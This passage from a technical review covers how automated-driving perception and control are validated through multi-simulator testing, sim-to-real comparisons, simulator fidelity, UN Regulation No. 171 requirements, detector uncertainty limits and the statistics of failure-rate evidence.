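The number of simulator-agnostic failures found in the same time is a better comparison, and by that measure the results were mixed. For DAVE-2, a network originally from NVIDIA, searching in Udacity alone found about as many as searching with the best pair of simulators. For TCP, a system that also uses a planned path, two of the three pairs found more than searches in one simulator.

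The rate also varied widely around the 70% average, by driving system and simulator pair. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures found for DAVE-2 were simulator-agnostic, compared with about 25% for TCP. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that one pair is better at exposing weaknesses in control and the other in perception. They did not test this explanation, and a developer with a new system would not know in advance which pair to choose.

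The requirement of five failures in five runs is strict as well. A road on which the car fails nine times out of ten would meet it only 59% of the time. The requirement sensibly excludes chance failures, but it also excludes real weaknesses that appear in most runs rather than all.

### Shared omissions

MultiSim assumes that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect in the driving system, and that a failure in only some of them depends on the simulator. But simulators can also give the same result because they leave out the same thing.

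The three simulators in the MultiSim experiments all showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather, because the researchers had aligned the scenes to make the tests comparable. Udacity and Donkey also use the same game engine, and the driving systems had learned from images from all three simulators. None of the scenes had fog, so a pass in all three is no evidence that the car can drive in fog. Similarly, if two simulators gave every pedestrian the same radar echo, as in the SMIRK tests, neither could reveal failures caused by differences in those echoes.

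Simulators can also share an unrealistic feature that causes failures. In BeamNG, the car often moved into the wrong lane near the end of a road, possibly because the road stopped after the last segment. This did not happen in the other two simulators, so the check could filter it out. If all three had shown the end of the road the same way, the failure would have counted as simulator-agnostic, although real roads rarely end like that.

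### Failures that appear in only one simulator

A failure that appears in only one simulator may be real if only that simulator includes its cause. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, provides evidence for this. The researchers tested two automated driving systems, each in a detailed simulator and a simpler, faster one. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator was CARLA. The simpler simulator could not reproduce a missed detection because it gave the software the exact positions of obstacles instead of sensor data.

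The two simulators produced the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for the other system, FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching results were passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. Counting only shared failures would therefore have left very few to investigate.

The paper states that most disagreements were failures that only the detailed simulator showed, but percentages in one of its footnotes imply the opposite. Other results are more informative. The researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the simpler simulator and reran them in the detailed one. In the pedestrian-braking scenario 20% failed, and for FrenetiX 16% did. In another scenario, where a slower vehicle moved into the car's lane, six searches in the simpler simulator found no failures that also occurred in CARLA, while searches in CARLA found an average of 129.

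SimFusion learns to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators will produce the same result. It uses the fast simulator when it predicts agreement with high confidence, and the detailed one otherwise. In the pedestrian-braking scenario, it found an average of 247 failures per search, compared with 76 for searches that used only CARLA for the same length of time.

An optional addition to MultiSim also predicts disagreements, but it skips those scenarios. This saves time, and it raised the share of simulator-agnostic failures for TCP from 26% to 44%. For DAVE-2, however, the predicted disagreements lay between the roads the car could handle and those it could not. Skipping them therefore leaves out tests that help show where a system reaches its limit.

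SimFusion's results depend on the detailed simulator being correct. Results in CARLA often change between runs, so some of the failures that appeared only there may have happened by chance. Repeating each one several times in CARLA would show which failures are consistent, but not whether they would happen on a real road.

A rule that counted only failures that occurred in both simulators would discard the 38 scenarios in which PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but not in Pro-SiVIC. According to Borg and colleagues, one of whom worked for Pro-SiVIC's maker, Pro-SiVIC specialises in accurate sensor models, while PreScan concentrates on physics and mechanics. If they are right, those 38 scenarios are good candidates for testing on a track.

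## What a simulator leaves out, and what approval rules ask of it

Borg and colleagues could not tell which of their two simulators was closer to reality, because they never tested PeVi in a physical car. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared lane keeping in a 1:16 scale electric car and in a simulator built to match it. The physical car failed more than a quarter of the tests that the simulated car passed.

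### A small car and its digital twin

The track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with four bends and no traffic, and the car drove at 5 km/h. The researchers built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one. They also matched the steering angles and the camera's height, field of view and frame rate.

They used three network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, and trained each one twice, once on 30 laps that a person drove in the simulator and once on 30 laps of the physical track. The simulated and physical cars therefore ran different networks of the same design, and some of the differences between the cars may come from training. A carmaker would more often test a network trained on real images in the simulator. The simulator's artificial images would be unfamiliar to that network, so the gap between simulated and real driving could well be larger.

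With normal images, all six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the road. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections than the simulated one, and the cars' positions on the road differed significantly between the simulator and the track. The steering angles did not differ significantly, so an engineer who compared only those would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

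Paths can differ even when the steering angles are similar, because the comparison counts how often angles occur, not when they occur. If a steering command takes effect 0.1 seconds late at this speed, the car turns 14 centimetres further along the track, which is more than a quarter of the track's width. Stocco and colleagues suggest mechanical delays and noisier images as causes, but did not test them separately.

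### Which failures carried over

The researchers then degraded the camera images while the cars drove, using 19 effects, each at five strengths. With three networks, that made 285 tests in each environment. A car passed if it completed the lap without leaving the road.

| Effect | Tests | Passed in the simulator | Passed on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
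| Fog, frost, snow and rain | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The totals are close, but they combine errors in opposite directions. The simulator underestimated the effect of blur and brightness and slightly overestimated the effect of resolution. Real images already contain some blur and uneven light, which may be why a little more of either was enough to make the physical car fail.

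Failures were also worse on the track. The physical car left the road and could not return in 191 tests. The simulated car did so in 152 and more often drifted off and recovered. Stocco and colleagues scored each failure by its type and by how early in the lap it happened. The score was the same in both environments in 58% of tests, worse on the track in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%.

These figures leave out part of the gap because the researchers added the same artificial fog to the images in both environments. The tests show how a physical car performs with artificial fog, but not whether that fog resembles real fog.

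The simulator also produced failures that did not occur on the track. In 36 further tests, the researchers altered every image with a pattern calculated to push the steering to one side. The simulated car failed 32 of these tests and the physical car failed 22. ISO 21448 doesn't cover deliberate attacks, but the result shows that a network can be easier to mislead in a simulator. The researchers attribute this to simulated pixels being cleaner and more predictable.

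A developer with limited track time has to choose which tests passed in simulation to repeat on the track. Stocco and colleagues ran each network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much the steering angle varied. In this analysis, 25 of the 86 simulated passes became failures on the track. Checking only the 42 with the greatest variation would have found 21 of the 25, whereas a random selection of 42 would have found about 12. In all four missed cases, the car left the track and did not return. The method helps decide what to test first, but the remaining tests may still include failures.

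### Four kinds of fidelity

A simulator can be realistic in one respect and crude in another, so it helps to consider separately how things look, how sensors respond to them, how the car moves and how other people behave.

| Kind of fidelity | How a shortcoming can hide a failure | How it can invent one |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Pedestrians never wear reflective strips | Flat, repetitive surfaces confuse a detector that works well on real ones |
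| Sensor physics | The sun is a bright disc that casts no glare on the rest of the image | A metal barrier reflects radar like a perfect mirror |
| Motion | The brakes respond instantly and the road is always dry | The brakes respond more slowly than in the real car |
| Behaviour of others | Drivers behind always leave enough room when the car brakes for nothing | A pedestrian keeps walking where a real one would stop |

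Simulators can easily get lens glare wrong. A few bright rings around the sun look convincing to a person, but real glare also scatters light across the rest of the image and lowers its contrast. A simulator that leaves out this scattered light can give the detector ten times as much contrast as it would have on the road.

Radar waves can reach an object indirectly, by bouncing off another surface. If a car is 40 metres ahead and a metal barrier runs 4 metres to the side, some of the waves bounce off the barrier on their way to the car and back. The radar then registers a second car, known as a ghost, at the mirror-image position, 8 metres to the side and 40.8 metres away. Software that has not recognised the barrier may treat the ghost as real traffic. A simulator that calculates only direct echoes never produces ghosts, so its tests would not reveal that a system brakes for them. SMIRK's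 simulator simplified the echo itself by making it the same for every pedestrian.

Fog can make a simulated car look safer than it is if it affects only one of the sensors. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases*, point out that simulators such as CARLA draw fog in the camera image but leave the lidar data unchanged. In reality, fog weakens a laser pulse on the way out and again on the way back. The strength of the echo is proportional to

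*β* e^(−2*αR*)/*R*²,

where *β* is how well the object reflects, *R* is its distance and *α* is how strongly the fog absorbs and scatters the light. If the fog affects laser light as much as visible light, *α* is about 0.03 per metre when visibility is 100 metres. The echo from a car 50 metres away then has only 5% of its strength in clear air. The droplets also reflect some light themselves. If their echo is the stronger one, the lidar reports a point in mid-air instead of the car.

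In a simulator without these effects, a lidar seems to work perfectly just when the camera fails, so tests would exaggerate the benefit of a second sensor. Li and colleagues added the missing physics to CARLA and found a group of weather-related failures that earlier researchers had overlooked.

They also describe how detailed graphics can slow a simulator until it needs two real seconds to calculate one simulated second. If the driving software uses the computer's ordinary clock, it then has twice as much time for each calculation. A calculation that takes 0.3 seconds appears to take 0.15, so at 108 km/h a real car would travel 4.5 metres further during it than the simulated car does. The mismatch can also cause a failure that would not happen on the road, because software that measures closing speed with the ordinary clock will calculate half the true speed and may brake too late.

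### Scenes from recordings and from generative models

One way to make a simulator look real is to build it from a recorded drive. Software fits a three-dimensional model of the street to the recorded images, then draws the street from new positions. This preserves real shop fronts, parked cars and dirty road surfaces. But the software has to estimate what was hidden from the recording car, and its pictures usually become less reliable as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path.

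A learned world model generates each new image from the previous ones and the car's movements. It doesn't need a recording of the particular street, so it can produce a far greater variety of scenes. But nothing guarantees that a parked van keeps its size or position from one image to the next.

Developers can measure the gap between real and simulated images by comparing pixels, but this can miss errors that matter for safety. A pedestrian 50 pixels tall and 20 wide covers about 0.05% of a high-definition image, so a generator could leave the person out and hardly change the average error. A better test is to give the driving system a real image and a simulated one from the same position and compare the detections or planned paths. This works only where a real image exists, so to learn whether the car would recover after drifting towards the kerb, someone has to drive a physical car under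 the same conditions.

Stocco and colleagues measured this when they needed to know the physical car's position on the road. They used a generative network to make simulated images look like photographs, and trained a second network to estimate the car's position from them. On 6,638 real images, its estimates were off by an average of 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the road's width, so the generated images had preserved the information needed for this task. But the researchers tested it on the same track they had used in training, and placed the car by hand at the same five distances from the centre line, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar roads.

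In tests, Openpilot's model drove about equally well whether it had learned from shifted real images or from generated ones. Because these tests took place in a simulator, they do not measure how much either kind of artificial scene differs from the real road.

Rare events are a harder problem for a generator. Suppose a lorry sheds its load once in 100,000 hours of driving, and a generator is trained on 10,000 hours of recordings. There is about a 10% chance that the recordings include such an event. If they don't, generating a million hours of new driving won't supply the missing information. Developers can request a shed load, and the generator may combine a road with boxes from elsewhere in its training data. The scene could reveal a weakness in the driving system, but it would be poor evidence of how boxes bounce and wouldn't show how often lorries shed them.

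Recordings also contain few collisions. A generator trained on them has few examples of the last half-second before an impact, and might make an obstacle fade or move aside because the recordings usually continue without a collision. If the driving system learned from the same recordings, the simulated tests will tend to leave out the situations that were missing from its training.

Li and colleagues raise a similar objection to learned models of lidar in fog, which need data that are hard to collect in bad weather. Their own physical formulas can be applied to fog denser than any in the recordings, but they include only the effects that someone wrote into them. For example, they ignore all reflections after the laser first hits a solid object. Ignoring these reflections is probably reasonable for lidar, but it would remove every ghost from a radar simulation.

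### What UN Regulation No. 171 requires

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets rules for level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. It took effect on 22 September 2024. In countries that apply it, an authority examines the system before approving the vehicle type. The United States does not belong to the underlying agreement, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes, so the Teslas and Fords in the crashes described earlier did not need this approval.

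The regulation covers functional insufficiencies, though it doesn't use that term. The authority must check that the manufacturer considered situations in which a system "free from faults" creates a safety risk, for instance because it misinterprets its surroundings.

Simulated evidence is optional and cannot replace the audit of the manufacturer's safety work, the physical tests or the monitoring of cars in use. With the authority's agreement, a manufacturer can use simulation to cover variations of a physical test. It can also use simulation to support its safety case, especially for scenarios that are hard to create on a track or in traffic. A manufacturer that uses simulation must show what the simulator is for, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and how well its results match physical tests.

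An annex sets out how to assess the credibility of the whole toolchain, meaning all the simulation tools and models together.

| Subject | What the manufacturer should show |
|---|---|
| Management | Which version of the tools produced which results |
| Staff | That the people who validate and use the tools have the right training and experience |
| Data | Where the data came from and how their quality affects the models |
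| Scope | What the tests are for, which assumptions limit them, and why the permitted difference from reality is acceptable |
| Verification | That the code and calculations are correct, and which inputs affect the results most |
| Validation | That the results match physical tests on chosen measures, such as detection rate or the moment braking begins |
| Uncertainty | How much the results could vary |

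If the results are uncertain, the manufacturer has to allow a safety margin. Suppose the simulated car starts braking 0.1 seconds earlier than the real one on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. A margin that covers the average plus two standard deviations is 0.3 seconds, or 9 metres at 108 km/h, so a simulated car that stops 5 metres short of an obstacle would not pass.

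The annex sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulated and physical results. This is sensible, because an error of 2 metres matters more in a car park than on an empty motorway, but it means that manufacturers propose their own tolerance and choose the scenarios used to check it. They may also validate only some of the models, such as those for the vehicle's motion, without comparing the complete simulation to a physical car. Most of the annex is phrased as what a manufacturer "should" do, which leaves much to the assessor's judgement. The assessor can test the complete simulation and ask the manufacturer to repeat virtual or physical tests if the results do not match.

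The measure used to compare a simulator with real tests also matters, because correlation can miss a constant error. If a real car stops 2, 4 and 6 metres from an obstacle in three tests and the simulated car stops 7, 9 and 11 metres away, the results are perfectly correlated even though the simulator is wrong by 5 metres every time.

Physical tests also have weaknesses. In the basic track tests, a car needs only two successful runs, with a third attempt if one of the first two fails. A car that fails 30% of the time would meet this requirement 78% of the time. To guard against this, UNECE also requires documents showing that the system succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests, and it asks authorities to vary the test conditions.

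### The duty to detect limits

Under the same regulation, a system must "aim to detect" when it reaches the limits of what it can do, and the manufacturer must consider fog, rain and light conditions among those limits. If the system detects that it is approaching a limit, it must warn the driver in good time. If it detects that it has exceeded one, it must alert the driver immediately and withdraw its assistance in a controllable way.

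UNECE wrote "aim to" rather than "must" because it accepts that detection will sometimes fail. The manufacturer must then convince the authority that the system is still free from unreasonable risk. It must also list the declared limits that the system cannot detect and explain why this does not make the system unsafe.

NHTSA asked Tesla a similar question in July 2026, more than two years after the fatal crash in poor visibility. Asking before approval is better. Simulation could help find limits the manufacturer has not yet discovered, if the simulator reproduces the condition that causes the problem. A simulator that reproduces glare but not the resulting loss of contrast would give false confidence in both the detector and the warning software.

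### Amendments in 2026

UN delegates have extended the regulation quickly. A second series of amendments allows cars to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists the series as adopted in June. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel for these manoeuvres on motorways but not on other roads, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group that considers the technology risky.

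GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) reproduces extracts from the working party's session reports. In them, China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's warned that the new features could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The task force's chair replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This did not answer the request for evidence, and the working party's chair invited all delegations to supply safety data.

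The working party also sent smaller changes to the earlier versions to a vote in November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists revised wording on detecting limits, on simulation data and on which simulation tools need a full assessment. A new paragraph covers tests whose outcomes cannot be repeated exactly, a common difficulty with learned driving systems.

Separate UN rules for fully automated vehicles, adopted in June, also require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria, as WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. These rules do not cover driver assistance.

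### What a validated simulator is validated for

The strongest reason to use a simulator is that some tests are too dangerous, or need conditions too rare, to carry out any other way. Testers can't have a child run in front of a car, and waiting for a suitable rainstorm can take months. Simulation also saves time. Even with a toy-sized car and about five minutes per test, the 285 tests with degraded images would take 24 hours of driving, whereas a company can run many simulations at once overnight.

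Simulated tests are also easier to repeat, although some simulators give different results from run to run. Conditions in physical tests also change. Stocco and colleagues had to recharge the small car whenever its battery voltage dropped too far, because a weak battery made it drive worse. Track tests also use substitutes for real objects, such as soft dummies in place of pedestrians. Tests with IIHS's standard dummy would not have revealed the problem with reflective strips.

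Simulators are most useful where physical comparisons are hardest to make. Developers can partly solve this problem by checking components separately, for example by measuring a lidar in a fog chamber, testing braking on a wet track and comparing simulated traffic with recordings. But a simulator can still be inaccurate as a whole when its components are accurate. With the small car, for example, similar steering angles led to different paths.

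UNECE defines validation in terms of a simulator's intended use. A simulator that correctly predicts stopping distances behind a stationary car in daylight is validated for that purpose, within the speeds and road conditions the developers checked. It may still be useless for testing whether the camera can detect a pedestrian at night.

A simulator's validation also depends on the driving system tested in it. With the same simulator and degraded images, DAVE-2's failures were on average 37% more severe on the track than in simulation, while Epoch's were only 2% more severe. The gap was smaller for Epoch partly because it failed most of the tests in both environments. But a new detector may also respond to image details that the old one ignored, so a manufacturer that replaces its detector should repeat at least some of the physical comparisons, even if the simulator has not changed.

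## A lidar detector whose error limit may not hold when conditions change

A detector that passes its tests in clear weather may perform worse in rain, even if nobody has changed it. Patel and Jung (2026) examined this problem in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, using learned detectors that find cars in lidar data. The detectors could keep wrong detections below 1% by discarding uncertain ones. But when an uncertainty cut-off chosen in one condition still met this limit in another, it discarded at least 71% of the correct detections. The recordings contained too few independent drives to prove that the limit held in any condition.

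### From acceptable risk to an error limit

Under ISO 21448, an acceptance criterion sets how much risk is tolerable for the whole vehicle. A validation target is a value, such as a distance driven without false braking, that developers use to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion. A performance target applies to a single component. It might limit how often a lidar detector reports a car that isn't there.

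Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through ISO's example for emergency braking. False braking may be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The average distance between such collisions is

*B* = *M*/*A*,

where *M* is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and *A* is the number of rear-end collisions. With 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, *B* is 3 million kilometres. This benchmark is strict in one respect, because most false braking causes no collision. It is lenient in another, because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision and could therefore cause more than it prevents.

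Developers then have to translate the limit for the vehicle into one for the detector. Many wrong detections do no harm, because the tracking software discards them or the supposed object is outside the car's path. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates this effect from recorded driving on German motorways, and finds that limiting vehicle failures to one per million hours requires a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵. *The missing link* (2021) starts instead from hazardous patterns of misperception. One such pattern would be missing a stopped car in many successive frames.

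The standard makes this translation harder than necessary. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that ISO defines risk in terms of harm to people but also applies the word to hazardous behaviour, which it never defines. A limit of one event per million hours is much stricter if the events are false braking than if they are injuries.

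Before computing any results, Patel and Jung set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, along with looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. They did not derive these limits from a vehicle's acceptable risk.

### Rejecting uncertain detections

Each of their detectors consists of four neural networks with the same design but different random starting values. If at least three of them report a car in roughly the same place, the software averages their boxes into one detection. Two measures then indicate how uncertain the detection is:

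*u*ₛ = 1 − (average overlap between pairs of boxes)

*u*ₑ = 1 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄)/4

The first measures disagreement about the car's position and size. The second measures doubt that a car exists. Each *s* is one network's confidence, or zero if that network reports nothing. If three networks report a car with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth reports nothing, *u*ₑ is 0.4.

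The software rejects every detection above a chosen cut-off. When it rejects a correct detection, the car will not react to that object, as with SMIRK's rejection step.

The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each frame and then averaged across frames. If one frame has one wrong detection out of two and another has none out of eight, the average is 25%, although only one of the ten detections is wrong. A frame with no accepted detections counts as 0%, so a detector could meet any limit by rejecting everything. Patel and Jung therefore also report how many correct detections remain.

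To choose a cut-off, they start with one that accepts almost nothing and raise it as long as the recordings show, with 95% confidence, that the error share is within the limit. This guarantee covers only data with the same mix of distances, weather and places as the recordings. To test it in another condition, they keep the same cut-off and calculate a range for the error share. The limit holds if the whole range is within it and fails if the whole range is above it. Otherwise the result is undetermined.

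### Distance, rain and a second dataset

The recordings came from KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of street driving. Patel and Jung compared near cars with far ones in both collections, and clear weather with rain in nuScenes. They also transferred cut-offs between the KITTI and nuScenes detectors. They repeated each test with five random splits of the data.

When they treated every frame as independent, the 1% limit failed in all five divisions for only one transfer, from nuScenes to KITTI with the position measure. It also failed in one division going from near to far cars on KITTI and in three going from far to near cars on nuScenes, but never in rain. At the 10% limit, cut-offs chosen for near cars failed for far cars, and cut-offs chosen for clear weather failed in rain, in each case in at least four of the five divisions for at least one of the two measures.

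The 1% limit held elsewhere mainly because so few detections passed the cut-offs. Even cut-offs chosen and used in the same condition typically kept no more than a third of the correct detections. Some of this loss is specific to these detectors. The nuScenes networks had only about half the usual training and found 40% of the labelled cars before any rejection.

A common way to judge an uncertainty measure is to compute the probability that it scores a random wrong detection higher than a random correct one. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows this probability for four transfers that failed at the 10% limit.

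| Change of condition | Measure | Separation score | Wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Position | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Position | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Position | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

In rain, the score did not fall, but the error share among accepted detections rose from 9% to 17%, partly because there were more wrong detections to begin with. Suppose a cut-off accepts 80% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones. If the share of all detections that are wrong rises from 33% to 42%, the share of accepted detections that are wrong rises from about 6% to 8%, even though the measure separates correct from wrong detections just as well. The wrong detections in rain were also spread differently across frames.

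The transfer to KITTI failed because the two detectors' uncertainty values were on different scales. The nuScenes cut-off accepted 8% of wrong detections on nuScenes but 25% on KITTI, even though the separation was better there. A developer who checked only the separation score would have expected an improvement.

Rain may not have caused the weather result, because the rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic. Some detections counted as wrong may be real cars that nobody labelled.

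### Too few separate drives

These results depend on counting each frame as new evidence, but successive labelled nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead, only 5 of 240 results were conclusive, compared with 168 before. All five showed that the 10% limit held, but the data did not show whether the target limits held.

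Showing that the detector meets its error limit takes a minimum number of sequences, even if it makes no errors. If the true error share is just above *α*, the chance that *n* independent sequences contain no error can be as high as (1 − *α*)^*n*. For a 1% limit, this chance falls to 5% only at 299 sequences, so choosing a cut-off takes at least that many. Testing the cut-off in another condition takes at least 368, because that test allows a smaller chance of a wrong conclusion. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

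At 20 seconds each, 368 scenes are only about two hours of driving. But they have to come from separate drives, because scenes recorded on the same afternoon share the same weather and often the same streets. For a rare condition such as dense fog, finding enough separate occasions may take longer than recording the scenes.

### Three million hours without a failure

The same arithmetic applies to failures of a whole vehicle. If failures occur independently at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of none in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). This equals 5% when *λn* is about 3, so after *n* hours without a failure the 95% upper limit on the rate is

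*λ* ≤ 3/*n*.

To show a failure rate below one per million hours, a developer needs three million hours without a failure. A thousand test cars, each driving an hour a day, would take more than eight years to reach that total. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. In the braking example, a benchmark of 3 million kilometres requires about 9 million kilometres without false braking.

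Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate is below the limit with 95% probability. The test is also hard for good systems to pass. A car that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance.

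Zhao and colleagues reduce the amount of road testing needed by including what assessors already know from design checks and earlier tests. Their method needs only a partial statement of that knowledge and assumes the least favourable case consistent with it. If assessors are 80% confident before road testing that the failure rate is below one per 10 million hours, they need about 1.7 million hours without a failure to be 95% confident that it is below one per million. If they start at 50%, they need 3.3 million hours. The reduction depends on the assessors' initial confidence, which is difficult to justify for a learned detector.

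Assessors also need logs that separate false alarms from missed hazards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that without this distinction, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to interpret the logs cautiously. False alarms are difficult to count because the car's reaction changes what happens next. If a car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

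### What a software update does to the evidence

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test driving supports a reliability claim only for the software version that did the driving, and each new version needs some road testing of its own. A developer with a thousand test cars and an update every two months collects about 60,000 hours per version. If there are no failures, that shows only that the failure rate is below one in 20,000 hours, a limit 50 times higher than the target of one per million hours.

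Discarding all earlier evidence seems wasteful if an update changes only the screen layout, but keeping all of it is risky if developers have retrained the detector, because fixing one weakness can introduce another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a compromise for a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, if assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones.

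More winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about the comparison. The researchers leave software updates to future work. A developer could run old recordings through the updated software to support the claim that it is no worse, but this would not reveal new failures in situations that the recordings lack.

### How an average hides glare

Suppose that clear driving makes up 99% of hours and causes one failure in 10 million hours, while glare makes up 1% and causes one failure in 10,000. The overall rate is

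0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶,

or about 1.1 failures per million hours. Glare contributes 1.0 of the 1.1, or 91%.

A developer who tests only in clear weather has a 74% chance of seeing no failures in three million hours, in which case the car will seem to meet the target. By contrast, about 30,000 hours of testing in glare would probably include three failures and expose the problem.

The failure rate also depends on how often each driver meets the condition. Someone who commutes towards the low sun and spends 5% of driving time in glare faces about 5.1 failures per million hours, almost five times the average. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that ISO requires developers to account for such links between scenarios and triggering conditions. Developers can set a separate validation target for each class of scenario, as Abbaspour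 and colleagues describe, so that a low average failure rate doesn't hide a high rate in one condition.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) measured this effect in a camera-based detector. The detector found 65% of people in street images, both overall and in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Their method estimates performance separately for each situation and weights it by how often the situation occurs. The average stays the same, but its stated uncertainty is about 21 times as large, because the method accounts for situations with little data and for uncertainty about how common each situation is.

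Twenty-two people are too few for a precise estimate, and several may have appeared in the same image. Even so, the result is poor enough to justify more tests in fog. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, which is doubtful when "foggy" covers both light mist and 50-metre visibility. When the researchers mislabelled clear-weather results as foggy, performance in fog looked better than it was.

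### Conditions missing from the list

If developers estimate risk by testing each known condition separately and adding up the results, they miss failures in conditions nobody has listed, and the estimate is too low. A fair sample of ordinary driving includes those conditions in proportion to how often they occur, which is the main advantage of long road tests. But the sample has to be very large, and an update to the system can make it obsolete.

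Many such conditions may also remain. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if many rare triggers together account for much of the risk, finding enough of them may be too expensive. For example, 10,000 triggers that each cause one failure every 100 million hours would together cause one failure every 10,000 hours. Fixing a hundred of them would remove only 1% of that risk.

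One way to estimate what remains unseen goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on German ciphers. As *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) explains, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly

*U*/*n*,

where *U* is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of observations. If 50 kinds of scenario appear exactly once in 10,000 stretches of driving, there is about a 0.5% chance that the next stretch will be of a new kind. The attraction of this method is that nobody has to guess what is missing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to kinds that have appeared too rarely for a reliable test.

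The formula assumes independent observations from the same mix of driving that customers will encounter. A fleet that tests only in summer will record no snow. The estimate is also imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/*n*, which for 10,000 observations means a typical error of up to 0.8 percentage points. That may be precise enough to show that a catalogue has large gaps, but not to support a limit of one in a million. The estimate also doesn't show whether the missing scenarios are dangerous.

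Another method estimates how much data would probably have revealed a missing category. In Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues' *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), a category that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios requires about 3,000 samples for 95% confidence, and one in 10,000 requires about 30,000. These figures follow the 3/*n* rule, but they come from artificial data with few categories. When the researchers sorted real motorway traffic, the 3,000-sample requirement rose to 3,853 with 64 categories and to about 30,000 with 128, because the finer sorting created rarer categories.

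This method gives developers a clear point at which to stop collecting data, but it can find only differences recorded in the data. Roßberg and colleagues sorted scenarios by the positions and speeds of vehicles, so a car driving into low sun would fall into the same category as one with the sun behind it. Collecting more of this data would never reveal glare as a new condition.

The choice of categories can also make coverage look better than it is. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) notes that a database divided only into motorway and non-motorway driving can reach full coverage immediately. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), 113,767 segments of simulated driving covered over 90% of the classes relevant to pedestrians but only 26% of the most detailed set of classes.

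In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues searched directly for unknown conditions. Experts first listed what might make a lidar detector miss a vehicle, such as other objects blocking the view. A statistical model learned how often each cause led to a miss, then flagged scenes to which it assigned a low probability. The experts inspected these scenes, which made up about 4% of the test set. They suspected dense traffic, and adding it to the model reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25%. They also suspected that whether vehicles were parked or moving mattered, but rejected the idea because adding it raised the number by 29%.

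This is the only one of these methods that can identify a specific new cause, but experts must recognise the cause in a flagged scene and have labels to test it with. Dense traffic might also merely accompany the real cause. Adee and colleagues accept that even repeated searches cannot show that the list is complete. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) concludes that complete ignorance of some conditions can never be ruled out on open roads.

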